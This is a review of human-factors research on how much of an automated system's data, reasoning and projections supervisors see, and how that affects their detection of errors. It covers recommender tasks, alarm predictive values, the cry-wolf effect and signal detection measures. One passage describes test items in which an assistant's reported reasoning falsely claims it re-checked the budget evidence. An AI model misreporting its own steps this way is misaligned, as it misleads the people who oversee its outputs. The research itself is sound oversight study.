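# How withholding details of automated output affects human supervisors' detection of errors

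## What supervisors see and how their error detection is measured

Many automated systems leave the final decision to a supervisor, a person who must accept, reject or act on the system's output. A control room operator decides whether to respond to an alarm, and a programmer decides whether to keep code written by a language model. Supervisors usually see only part of the information behind the output. Researchers study how the missing information changes what supervisors do, especially whether they still notice when the system is wrong. This research began in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and now extends to artificial intelligence.

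*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) had students act as supervisors who sent one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. Software called the Recommender listed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the supervisor had up to 30 seconds to choose. The better vehicle had the lower scores for travel time, fuel use and ease of discovery, weighted by how much each counted on that mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change the scores. The Recommender picked the wrong vehicle on one mission in five.

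Suppose that fuel carries 80% of the weight and that rain on Vehicle 1's route will raise its fuel use, but the Recommender's calculation leaves the rain out. The Recommender lists Vehicle 1 as Plan A, although Vehicle 2 is now the better choice. A supervisor who sees only "Plan A: Vehicle 1" can judge it only by the software's track record. A supervisor who also sees the map can find the error, given time to redo the calculation, because the map shows a rain symbol on the route with its effect on fuel use beside it. A chart of the Recommender's own calculation makes the error quicker to find, because the fuel bar for Vehicle 1 shows the old score and has no rain symbol above it. The students always had the map, and the researchers varied whether they also had the chart, along with a table marking the better vehicle on each score.

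### What a display can leave out

The map and the chart would both count as "showing the working", but they contain different kinds of detail. The map shows raw data about the situation, while the chart shows the system's reasons, meaning what it calculated from those data. Verification means checking an output against other information before deciding on it, and that information can't come from the output itself. Researchers who study alarms call it validity information. With the chart alone, the supervisor would have seen a fuel bar with nothing visibly wrong, because the error appears only when the bar is compared with the map.

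A display can also omit the projected results of following the system's advice, the certainty of the advice or of those projections, and the steps the system took. For a language model, the closest thing to a record of those steps is often its reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer.

The steps an automated system reports need separate treatment from other details because the report can be false. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes test items that show this. The overseers were language models, but the items would also work for people. In one item, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service, and an assistant program wrongly recommends Chateau West, which is in the second-highest of four price tiers. The overseer sees seven excerpts from customer reviews, including a complaint about a substandard $80 meal.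 One version shows only the recommendation and the reviews. Another adds eight steps, including a false statement that the assistant re-examined the budget evidence and confirmed that the restaurant qualifies. Half of the conditions also omit the labels linking each review to a restaurant. Without them, the overseer can read the whole complaint but cannot tell that it concerns Chateau West, so a display can show all the evidence and still withhold what it is about.

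Experiments often combine several of these details. Many follow a three-level scheme that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) drew up for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 is the reasoning behind that action and the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 is the projected outcome, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about the projection. The scheme is based on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but the Army researchers did not require the levels of a display to do the same. They suggested that a supervisor under time pressure might need only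 the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that eight had used this scheme. One concerned a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Its display gave the robot's current resources (level 1), its priorities while following the squad (level 2) and the effect on its future resources (level 3), together with the uncertainty in all of this. Transparency, in this literature, is how much of a system's data, reasons and expected results its display shows the supervisor. The word has a nearly opposite use in remote control, where a "transparent" robot is one so unobtrusive that the operator forgets it is there. van de Merwe and colleagues separate the two senses as "seeing into" and "seeing through".

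The scheme's levels describe the system, not the world around it, so raw data and records of steps have no level. Researchers also group the levels differently. The plainer display in the vehicle task corresponds roughly to level 1, and the fuller one adds levels 2 and 3 together, so readers cannot tell whether the reasons or the projections caused a difference in results between the two displays.

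Chen and colleagues at the Army laboratory expected a transparent display to lead supervisors to accept more of a system's right proposals and override more of its wrong ones. Testing these two predictions takes separate measurements. The researchers did not expect transparency to raise trust in itself, since a supervisor who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

### Four outcomes and two rates

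An output is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers use the same technical names for different outcomes, depending on what they treat as the target of detection.

| Output | Supervisor | Plain description | Name in advice studies | Name in fault-finding studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct acceptance | Hit | Correct rejection |
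| Right | Rejects | Needless rejection | Miss | False alarm |
| Wrong | Accepts | Undetected error | False alarm | Miss |
| Wrong | Rejects | Detected error | Correct rejection | Hit |

The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor accepts. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor rejects or corrects. The two rates are calculated from different sets of outputs, so one can rise while the other falls.

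In the vehicle task, rejecting Plan A means choosing Plan B, so a supervisor who rejects a wrong recommendation also corrects it. In other work, a supervisor can detect an error without arriving at a right answer. The Army researchers listed a further case in which the operator rightly overrides the system but then makes a wrong adjustment. Similarly, a reviewer may throw out a faulty paragraph and write another faulty one.

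"Hit" is the term most likely to mislead. In research on alarms and inspection, it means catching a real problem, such as a defective item on a production line. In research on advice, including that of Tatasciore and colleagues, it means accepting correct advice, so a higher hit rate there is not evidence of better error detection. A study's subject does not reliably indicate which meaning applies, since Chen, Zheng and colleagues studied recommendations but counted a rejected error as a hit. Alarm studies also measure the response rate, the share of alarms (or of silent periods) on which the supervisor acts directly. Whether a high response rate is desirable depends on the alarm's predictive value, the probability that there is a real problem when the alarm sounds.

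### Sensitivity and response bias

A supervisor could detect every error by rejecting every output. To separate skill from a general tendency to reject, researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks like hearing a faint tone against noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for human oversight of AI, where the supervisor has to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

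The theory assumes that each output leaves the supervisor with an impression of how right it looks. Right outputs look better on average, but impressions vary, so those from right outputs and those from wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves. The supervisor accepts anything that looks better than some cut-off, called the criterion. Let H be the share of right outputs that the supervisor accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor accepts. The error detection rate is then 1 − F. The two standard measures are

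d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for z.

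Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and a value of 0 means that the supervisor cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. With H and F defined as above, a negative c means that the supervisor leans towards accepting outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

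Under the fault-finding convention, the hit rate for the same answers becomes 1 − F and the false-alarm rate becomes 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and only the sign of c changes. A negative c in the restaurant study therefore means a tendency to reject. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors also omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the sign again.

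The measures can diverge, as in this hypothetical example. A supervisor judges 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, with the details hidden, then judges a comparable set with the details shown.

| Invented figures | Details hidden | Details shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| H | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.40 |
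| d′ | about 1.67 | about 1.90 |
| c | about −0.31 | about −0.70 |

With the details shown, the supervisor is more accurate and more sensitive, but lets through eight errors instead of six. The two curves are further apart, which alone would have reduced the number of missed errors. Had c stayed at −0.31 while d′ rose to 1.90, the supervisor would have let through only about 5 of the 20 wrong outputs. But the cut-off also moved towards acceptance, which more than cancelled the gain.

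A supervisor with a negative c leans towards accepting outputs, which often works well when most of them are right. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate. Response bias, which c measures, is different from automation bias, which means using a system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition that Tatasciore and colleagues quote. Automation bias can lead a supervisor to follow a wrong recommendation despite visible signs against it, or to overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. It concerns how the supervisor reached a decision, whereas c only summarises the decisions themselves, so a supervisor who checks everything carefully and one who checks nothing could both have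 a c of −0.70.

### Why error detection needs its own figure

Accuracy depends on how many outputs are wrong. The invented example has four right outputs for each wrong one, so the fuller display's extra correct acceptances outnumber its extra undetected errors. If half the outputs were wrong and the supervisor's two rates stayed the same, accuracy would be just under 79% with the details hidden and 77.5% with them shown, reversing the ranking. In the original example, the fuller display prevents six needless rejections but lets through two more errors, so it is worse if an undetected error does more than three times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it easily can in medicine or aviation.

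Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a broadly similar shift. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the designs, but participants who received a recommendation needed less evidence to answer that the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 lower than that of people working unaided, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. The study counts a "hit" whenever someone correctly finds a theme, whatever the AI recommended, so it does not measure how often people detected errors in the advice.

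Reporting d′ alongside accuracy does not solve the problem, because d′ still rises if H rises enough to outweigh a rise in F. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their vehicle experiments, sensitivity was higher with the fuller display because people accepted right advice more often, not because they rejected wrong advice more often. The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change merely because the supervisor's leaning has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption, but graded ratings can. Some of the apparent gain in sensitivity from a fuller display could therefore come from a greater willingness to accept advice.

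The error detection rate is imprecise because it rests on few observations. Each participant in the vehicle task judged 50 missions with each display, and the recommendation was wrong in only about ten of them. If a supervisor's true detection rate is 70%, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for a correct acceptance rate of 87.5% measured on the other forty missions. If a participant rejects all ten wrong recommendations, F is 0 and its z is infinite, so researchers usually substitute 0.05 (half an error divided by ten). An experiment can therefore have enough data to show a modest rise in correct acceptance but too few wrong outputs to show a change of the same size in error detection.

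## Alarms shown without the data behind them

The students in the vehicle task could always look at the map, but a supervisor who receives a plain alarm often has no similar information to check. A remote smoke detector signals a fire in a building the supervisor cannot see, and an icing alert in a cockpit lights up without the measurements that triggered it. The supervisor can then judge the alarm only by how often past alarms turned out to be real.

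### Predictive values

An alarm's predictive value, the chance that it signals a real problem, has a counterpart for silence: the probability that nothing is wrong when the alarm has not sounded. Both depend on the base rate, which is how common problems are, as well as on the quality of the detector. Let b be the base rate, h the share of problems that set off the alarm and f the share of normal cases that also set it off. Then

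predictive value of an alarm = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

predictive value of silence = (1 − f)(1 − b) / [(1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − h)b]

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) simulated a chemical plant in which an alarm inspected containers of finished product. The alarm sounded for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. If 100 out of 300 containers are faulty, it sounds for 80 faulty containers and 80 good ones, so its predictive value is 0.5. If only 50 out of 1,000 are faulty, the same alarm sounds for 40 faulty containers and 380 good ones, and its predictive value falls to about 0.1. Silence, however, becomes better evidence that a container is good, since 570 of the 580 silent cases are good.

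The researchers used this effect to create five versions of the plant. The last column below gives the best score possible using the alarms alone, if both kinds of mistake count equally.

| Faulty containers | Predictive value of an alarm | Predictive value of silence | Best score on alarms without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.98 | 90% |
| 18% | 0.3 | 0.93 | 70% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 0.86 | 50% |
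| 54% | 0.7 | 0.72 | 70% |
| 81% | 0.9 | 0.41 | 90% |

The upper rows are closer to real working conditions, because serious hazards are rare and designers set alarms to go off easily so that they miss few hazards. In some air traffic control systems that warn of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of alarms may be false, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007).

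Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance is acting on an alarm as if the problem were real, and reliance is taking no action while the alarm is silent. In Meyer's account, false alarms weaken compliance and missed problems weaken reliance. The loss of compliance after many false alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect.

### When there is no way to check

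If ignoring a real alarm is as bad as answering a false one, the best policy is to answer every alarm when the predictive value is above 0.5 and none when it is below. The expected share of alarms handled correctly is then the larger of the predictive value and one minus that value. Supervisors who see only the alarm cannot tell a real one from a false one, so answering only some alarms cannot do better.

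In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered a larger share of the alarms when more of them were real, a pattern called probability matching. Only about 10% responded in an all-or-nothing way. Matching reduces accuracy. When 30% of alarms are real, someone who answers 30% of them at random makes the right decision on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them, while someone who ignores them all is right on 70%.

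Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in total. In the first, 56 students had no way to check the alarm. A red or green light appeared for each container, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. The student also had to order chemicals at the same time by solving subtraction problems. A right decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order earned 1.5. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each mistake. The researchers then showed them the alarm's exact record, so ignorance of its predictive value cannot explain their later decisions.

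In the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alarms when the predictive value was 0.1 and almost all when it was 0.7 or 0.9. The average response rates at 0.5 and below resembled probability matching, but individual students in those three groups responded quite differently. Of these 35 students, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. Those with mixed responses mostly answered more often than matching would predict. For example, they answered 66% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.5 and 20% at 0.1.

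The mixed responses lowered the scores. If the 16% of alarms that students in the 0.1 group answered were in effect a random selection, the group was right on about 77% of alarms. They would have been right on 90% if they had ignored every alarm. The 0.7 and 0.9 groups came closer to their best possible scores because 16 of their 21 students answered nearly every alarm.

However, a high score can hide a dangerous result. In a batch of 100 containers, five of them faulty, an alarm might sound for four of the faulty ones and 38 of the good ones. A supervisor who stops only the containers that set off the alarm makes 61 correct decisions and catches four of the five faulty containers. A supervisor who ignores every alarm makes 95 correct decisions but catches none. The error detection rate does not reveal this problem either. Calculated on the alarms alone, it is perfect for the second supervisor,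 who rejects all 38 false alarms, but the correct acceptance rate is zero because the four true alarms are rejected too. Needless rejections can do the most damage when alarms are weak, whereas with advice the worry is usually that people accept too much.

Ignoring alarms is "rational" only under the experiment's scoring rule. At a predictive value of 0.1, there are nine false alarms for each real one, so responding to all of them is better if missing a real problem is more than nine times as bad as responding needlessly, as it may well be in a power station. For high-risk settings where operators can't check whether an alarm is real, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, as airlines already do with cockpit collision warnings.

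### When the supervisor can check the data

The next experiment added validity information. Its 80 students could open a menu, select the container and see an image of the heat inside it. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the orders. The image was always accurate, so a check always led to the right decision.

Students who had the image checked most of their alarms and hardly ever ignored one. In the groups at 0.1 and 0.3, only two students ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90% or more.

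| Predictive value of an alarm | Best score without checking | Correct decisions with checking available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 87% |

People now made their best decisions with the least reliable alarms, because they trusted those alarms least and checked them most. Checking an alarm raises both the correct acceptance rate and the error detection rate, because it shows the supervisor whether the alarm is real.

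The 87% score at a predictive value of 0.9 is lower than the roughly 90% a student would have scored by accepting every alarm. Accepting was right nine times in ten and checking was right every time, so the shortfall must come from alarms that got no response, where the decision was wrong nine times in ten. A container passed automatically after five seconds, so an alarm that a busy student failed to answer counted as ignored. If students had accepted all the other alarms, leaving 4% unanswered would have lowered the score to 87%. If they had checked a third of the alarms, leaving about 8% unanswered would have had the same effect.

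### Why people check too much

Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check most often when half of the alarms were real, because uncertainty is greatest then. They expected few checks when nine in ten alarms were real or nine in ten were false, since both cases leave equally little doubt. Students often accepted the mostly real alarms without checking, but they kept checking the mostly false ones even though nearly every check showed a false alarm.

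In the three groups at 0.5 and below, students who could check the alarms did worse on the other task, sending an average of 60.5 correct orders, compared with 74.7 in the corresponding groups that could not check. These figures come from separate experiments with different students, so the exact difference is uncertain. Its size is plausible because, at a base rate of 5%, the alarm sounds 42 times per 100 containers, and checking every alarm takes more than five minutes of a 13-minute block.

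Was this a sensible price? Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule, proposed by Yang, for when checking pays. Checking an alarm that one would otherwise ignore helps only if the alarm is real. Checking one that one would otherwise accept helps only if it is false. Let p be the predictive value, K the cost of a check, M the difference in payoff between catching and missing a real problem, and N the difference between correctly dismissing a false alarm and acting on it. Checking is the best choice when

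K/M < p < 1 − K/N

In the chemical plant, M and N were both four points, the difference between minus two and plus two. Students who could not check sent about 75 orders in 13 minutes, or one every ten seconds, so an eight-second check meant giving up roughly 1.2 points. On this estimate, checking was worthwhile only for predictive values between about 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.1, students who checked gave up 1.2 points for an expected gain of 0.4.

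The participants' behaviour would make sense if they treated a missed fault as a loss of nine or ten points instead of two. The chemical plant scenario may have encouraged this. Manzey and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that people forgive themselves more easily for following a wrong signal than for ignoring a correct one.

An experiment on visual search supports the idea that people dislike missing things. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurry grid of digits for one second, along with an automated verdict on whether it contained a 3. Students gained ten points for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and lost two for taking a second look. They looked again more often after "no target" than after "target", even when the two verdicts were equally reliable. They also looked again more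 often when the task was described as cancer screening than as sorting two types of tissue, though mainly with a system prone to false alarms. Even in the tissue version, where neither answer was meant to seem dangerous, they checked "no target" more often. The researchers point out that students were still searching for a 3, so the neutral description may not have removed their sense that they could miss something.

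### More effort and more work

Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. To check an alarm, 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less than the students with the eight-second check, but the pattern across the five groups stayed the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. Correct decisions were again most common when the predictive value was 0.1.

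Extra work had a larger effect. In the last experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant between tanks, opening and closing valves in a set order that took at least 40 seconds. When the alarms' predictive value was 0.1, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they accepted most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5, so the busier students came closer than the others to checking only in the range where it is worthwhile by the calculation above.

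Skipping checks made their decisions less accurate. Without checking, ignoring an alarm with a predictive value of 0.1 is right 90% of the time and accepting one with a value of 0.7 is right 70% of the time, while a check is always right. Correct decisions were accordingly most frequent at 0.1 and fell almost steadily as the predictive value rose, with a small recovery at 0.9. But the mistakes at 0.1 were missed faults, and the cry-wolf effect had returned even though the data were still available.

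Schuler found the same pattern in a different setting, with 125 students who steered a tracking marker while watching for threats in drone images. The alarm had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the one in the chemical plant. Students could open the images at any time, but doing so lost them about four points on the tracking task, and a correct decision about a threat gained them five at most. By the rule above, checking was never worthwhile. Nobody told the students the alarm's predictive value, so they had to learn it from feedback after each trial. When it was 0.18, they dismissed 8% of alarms without looking in the first 25 trials and 36% in the last 25. They still checked 59% of alarms at the end and decided correctly on 86%, compared with the 82% they would have scored by ignoring every alarm.

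Bliss had already found in a 2003 review of earlier experiments that people are less likely to respond to every alarm or to none when they have information about whether an alarm is valid. At most 12% of participants responded that way when they could check, compared with up to 52% when they could not. The later experiments showed that, for the data to help, checking them must take little time and attention. Their results also set an upper limit on the benefit, because the images in both simulations showed conclusively whether an alarm was valid, while real instrument readings often leave some doubt.

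### Problems that set off no alarm

An alarm system can also be wrong when it stays silent. In the chemical plant without checks, students rarely acted on a green light, which meant no alarm, except when green lights were correct only 41% of the time. Even then, only two of the ten students came to treat nearly every green light as an alarm, although doing so would have been right 59% of the time.

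Students who could check were far more sensitive to missed faults. At a predictive value of 0.98 they checked almost no green lights, but at 0.93 they checked about 40%. Under the heavier workload, students checked only about 9% at 0.93. Supervisors may therefore need spare time to compensate for a detector that occasionally misses problems.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, measured how many problems people catch when an alarm misses them. Engineering students in a flight simulation watched four gauges while doing two other tasks. The gauges failed 16 times every ten minutes, and the alarm missed one, two, four or five of those failures, depending on the group.

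| Failures without an alarm, of 16 | Share of these that students caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 75% |

People noticed a smaller share of the failures the alarm missed when the alarm was more reliable, even though the gauges were in plain view. The differences were not statistically significant, and the 51% is based on only 39 missed failures across the whole group. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports the same tendency in earlier work by Bailey and Scerbo, where people detected fewer missed failures with more reliable systems, at reliabilities of 87%, 98% and 99.7%.

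The more reliable alarm can still be a good choice when people catch a smaller share of the failures it misses, because it misses fewer. Every group with an alarm detected more failures, counting those the alarm signalled, than a group without one. The group whose alarm missed five in 16 failures needed a lot of attention to do so. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the gauges about as much as people with no alarm.

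Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also reduce people's reliance on silence. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that they do, though they had not designed their experiments to test this. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) found that the predictive value of alarms affected how far people relied on silence, although missed problems did not affect how people responded to alarms. If that is right, a detector with a low threshold may lead supervisors to spend time checking for problems when it is silent, even though the low threshold makes its silence more trustworthy.

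### Alarms that signal degrees of likelihood

An ordinary alarm reduces a measurement to yes or no. A container just over the limit sets off the same red light as one far beyond it, so the operator cannot tell from the alarm how strong the evidence is. A likelihood alarm restores some of this information by adding a second threshold, so that weaker evidence produces an amber warning instead of a red alarm.

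*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared the two designs in the same chemical plant with 60 participants. Both systems reacted to 68 of 100 containers. The ordinary one showed a red alarm for all 68, while the likelihood system showed 16 red alarms, 14 of them real, and 52 amber warnings.

| Response | Ordinary alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
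|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on it, no check available | About two thirds | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on it directly, check available | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked it, check available | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When participants could not check, those with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions, because the extra colour gave them information about each container that they could not get from the alarm's average record. When they could check, participants were equally accurate with both designs because they looked up most of the uncertain cases anyway. Those with the likelihood alarm also completed more orders, whether or not they could check, so the design saved effort even when it did not improve accuracy.

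The alarm with two thresholds still produced a cry-wolf effect. When people had no way to check the warnings, they ignored more than two thirds of the amber ones and let through any faulty containers those had flagged. The effect had shifted to the amber warnings, where it does the least harm if the designer sets the second threshold correctly.

Adding more alarm stages may help further. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found fewer wrong decisions with a four-stage system than with either a three-stage or an ordinary one. Schuler, however, describes a radar simulation in which a likelihood display did not improve people's ability to tell submarines from other objects, although it changed their response bias and where they looked.

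A simpler measure is to tell supervisors how accurate the alarm has been, but the effect depends on which figures they are given. Schuler reanalysed an experiment in which three groups of 20 used the same drone alarm. Its alarms were correct 54% of the time and its silences 92% of the time; these are its predictive values. In the second half of the trials, the group told only that the system was right 74% of the time checked 49% of silent periods. The group told its detection rates (the share of threats that set off the alarm and the share of safe scenes that did not) checked 64%. The group told the predictive values checked 14%, which was appropriate given how reliable the silences were, and had the highest total scores. A single accuracy figure hides the fact that silences are more reliable than alarms, and users given detection rates can't work out the predictive values without a base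 rate, which they weren't told.

In a further experiment, Schuler withheld the alarm's record from one group of 26 students and gave it to two others, as percentages or as counts. The alarm's predictive value was 0.67. The groups' total scores did not differ significantly. In the third quarter, the informed groups accepted 56% to 57% of alarms without checking, compared with 48% in the uninformed group, which reached 55% only in the last quarter. Every trial ended with feedback on whether the decision had been right, so the uninformed students could work out the record.

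## Advice shown without the reasons for it

Unlike an alarm, advice proposes an answer that the supervisor could often work out independently. The supervisor may be able to see the data but not the system's reasons, as was the case for students in the vehicle task who had the map without the chart. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used that task in a series of experiments to measure the effect of the fuller display.

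### How a recommendation goes wrong

Each mission's map has four symbols for conditions such as rain, and a symbol changes a vehicle's score only if it is on that vehicle's route. After these adjustments, the right choice is the vehicle with the lower scores on the criteria with the greater combined weight. In this example, the scores are invented and there is a storm on Vehicle 1's route.

| Criterion and weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
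|---|---|---|
| Travel time, 45% | 20 + 14 for the storm = 34 | 26 |
| Ease of discovery, 45% | 30 | 25 |
| Fuel use, 10% | 40 | 45 |

Vehicle 2 is better on travel time and discovery, which together carry 90% of the weight. If the Recommender misses the storm, it gives Vehicle 1 a travel time of 20. Vehicle 1 then leads on time and fuel, which together carry 55% of the weight, and becomes Plan A. The same happens if the Recommender includes the storm but adds only 4 for it. If it adds 10, the travel time is still wrong, but it recommends the right vehicle. The researchers put harmless errors like this into 10% of the missions where the recommendation was right, so that students could not reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

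The low-detail display shows only how the Recommender weighs the criteria, using taller table rows for heavier weights, so it would look the same in all of these cases. The high-detail display adds the chart and marks the better vehicle on each criterion. The chart also gives the number that the Recommender added or subtracted for each condition, so someone comparing it with the map can spot a storm that the Recommender miscalculated as well as one it missed.

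### Six experiments combined

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments comparing the two displays, four earlier and two new, and gave more weight to those that measured the difference more precisely.

| Measure | Effect of the high-detail display |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | Higher |
| Error detection rate | No significant change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Response bias (c) | Stronger leaning towards agreement |
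| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Trust and perceived usability | Higher |

The results for time, workload, trust and usability each come from five of the six experiments.

The changes were small in the first new experiment. Its 73 students accepted 88% of correct recommendations with low detail and 92% with high detail, while response bias (c) moved from −0.30 to −0.48. Sensitivity did not differ. Error detection rates estimated from these averages are roughly 72% with low detail and 67% with high detail, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Over 50 missions, high detail therefore led the average student to accept one or two more correct recommendations and perhaps to miss half an error more.

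All four earlier experiments had found higher sensitivity with more detail, but neither new one found a clear gain. In the first, the two displays alternated unpredictably, and each mission began with a six-second preview of the map. The researchers suspected that one or both of these features had weakened the effect, so they removed both and tested another 88 students. With more detail, correct acceptance rose again and correct decisions were faster. The overall test for sensitivity narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), although the 95% interval for the difference between the displays lay above zero. Students also seemed to need practice to benefit. Those who used the high-detail display in the first of three blocks did no better than those who began with low detail, but in the last block they were more sensitive and faster.

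A larger experiment gives a better measurement of error detection. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 100 missions with each display and made the Recommender wrong on 25 of each hundred. About half of the students also saw how confident the Recommender was. The other 64 had these results:

| | Low detail | High detail |
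|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The error detection rates for all 131 students were also 72% and 73%. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of six, on the cautious assumption that a student's rates with the two displays are unrelated. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

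The stronger leaning towards agreement is not necessarily a fault. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the most accurate cut-off is

c = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

where p is the share of recommendations that are right. With p at 0.75, the best value of c is about −0.61 for the students' sensitivity with low detail and −0.50 for their sensitivity with high detail. Their actual values were −0.23 and −0.40, so they were still rejecting more often than was best for accuracy, and the fuller display brought them closer to the ideal. The verdict changes if missing an error is three times as bad as rejecting good advice. The best c is then zero, and the fuller display moves students further from it.

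### Why more detail catches so few extra errors

One possible explanation is that the details reassure people who barely read them, since a screen full of calculations may make any recommendation look sound. Tatasciore and colleagues link the pattern to automation bias. But reassurance alone would make students accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. In the 2024 experiment, acceptance of correct advice rose from 85% to 91%. If the students had only become more willing to accept advice, and no better at telling right advice from wrong, their error detection would have fallen from 72% to about 61%. It was 73%, so they must have got some useful information from the chart.

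Reassurance may still explain part of the effect. The first of the two new experiments fits this explanation well, since students agreed more without becoming more sensitive. In a 2021 experiment on managing several vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues found that more detail reduced both error detection and sensitivity. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency made people depend more on automation.

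Another explanation is that students use the details to confirm correct advice. The design of the task makes this plausible, because the chart exposes the student's mistakes better than the Recommender's. If a student overlooks a storm that the Recommender accounts for, the chart shows the storm symbol, so the student can see why the two answers differ and accept the recommendation. If the Recommender also leaves out the storm, the chart has no symbol and nothing on it conflicts with the student's reading. A student who notices a storm that the Recommender leaves out has a reason to reject the advice even without the chart.

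On this account, more detail should reduce needless rejections, speed up decisions and leave error detection about the same. The 2024 results match, with needless rejections falling from 15% to 9%. Before they had any advice, the same students chose the wrong vehicle on about 17% of practice missions, so they made plenty of mistakes for the chart to correct. But the published results don't show where students looked, and Tatasciore and colleagues propose eye-tracking to find out how people use the display.

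The practice missions also suggest that wrong advice misleads people. Students working alone picked the right vehicle about 83% of the time, but they rejected only 72% or 73% of wrong recommendations. Some apparently accepted a wrong recommendation when they would have chosen correctly on their own. The comparison is imperfect because the Recommender's mistakes always involved a condition that changed the outcome, and such missions may be harder than average.

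People may also find it too demanding to combine the details with their own reading of the map. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) supports this idea, reporting that in the same kind of task, more detail improved decisions only for people who were better at controlling their attention. The need for practice also supports it, as does the finding that students who could choose their display asked for high detail on only about 41% of missions.

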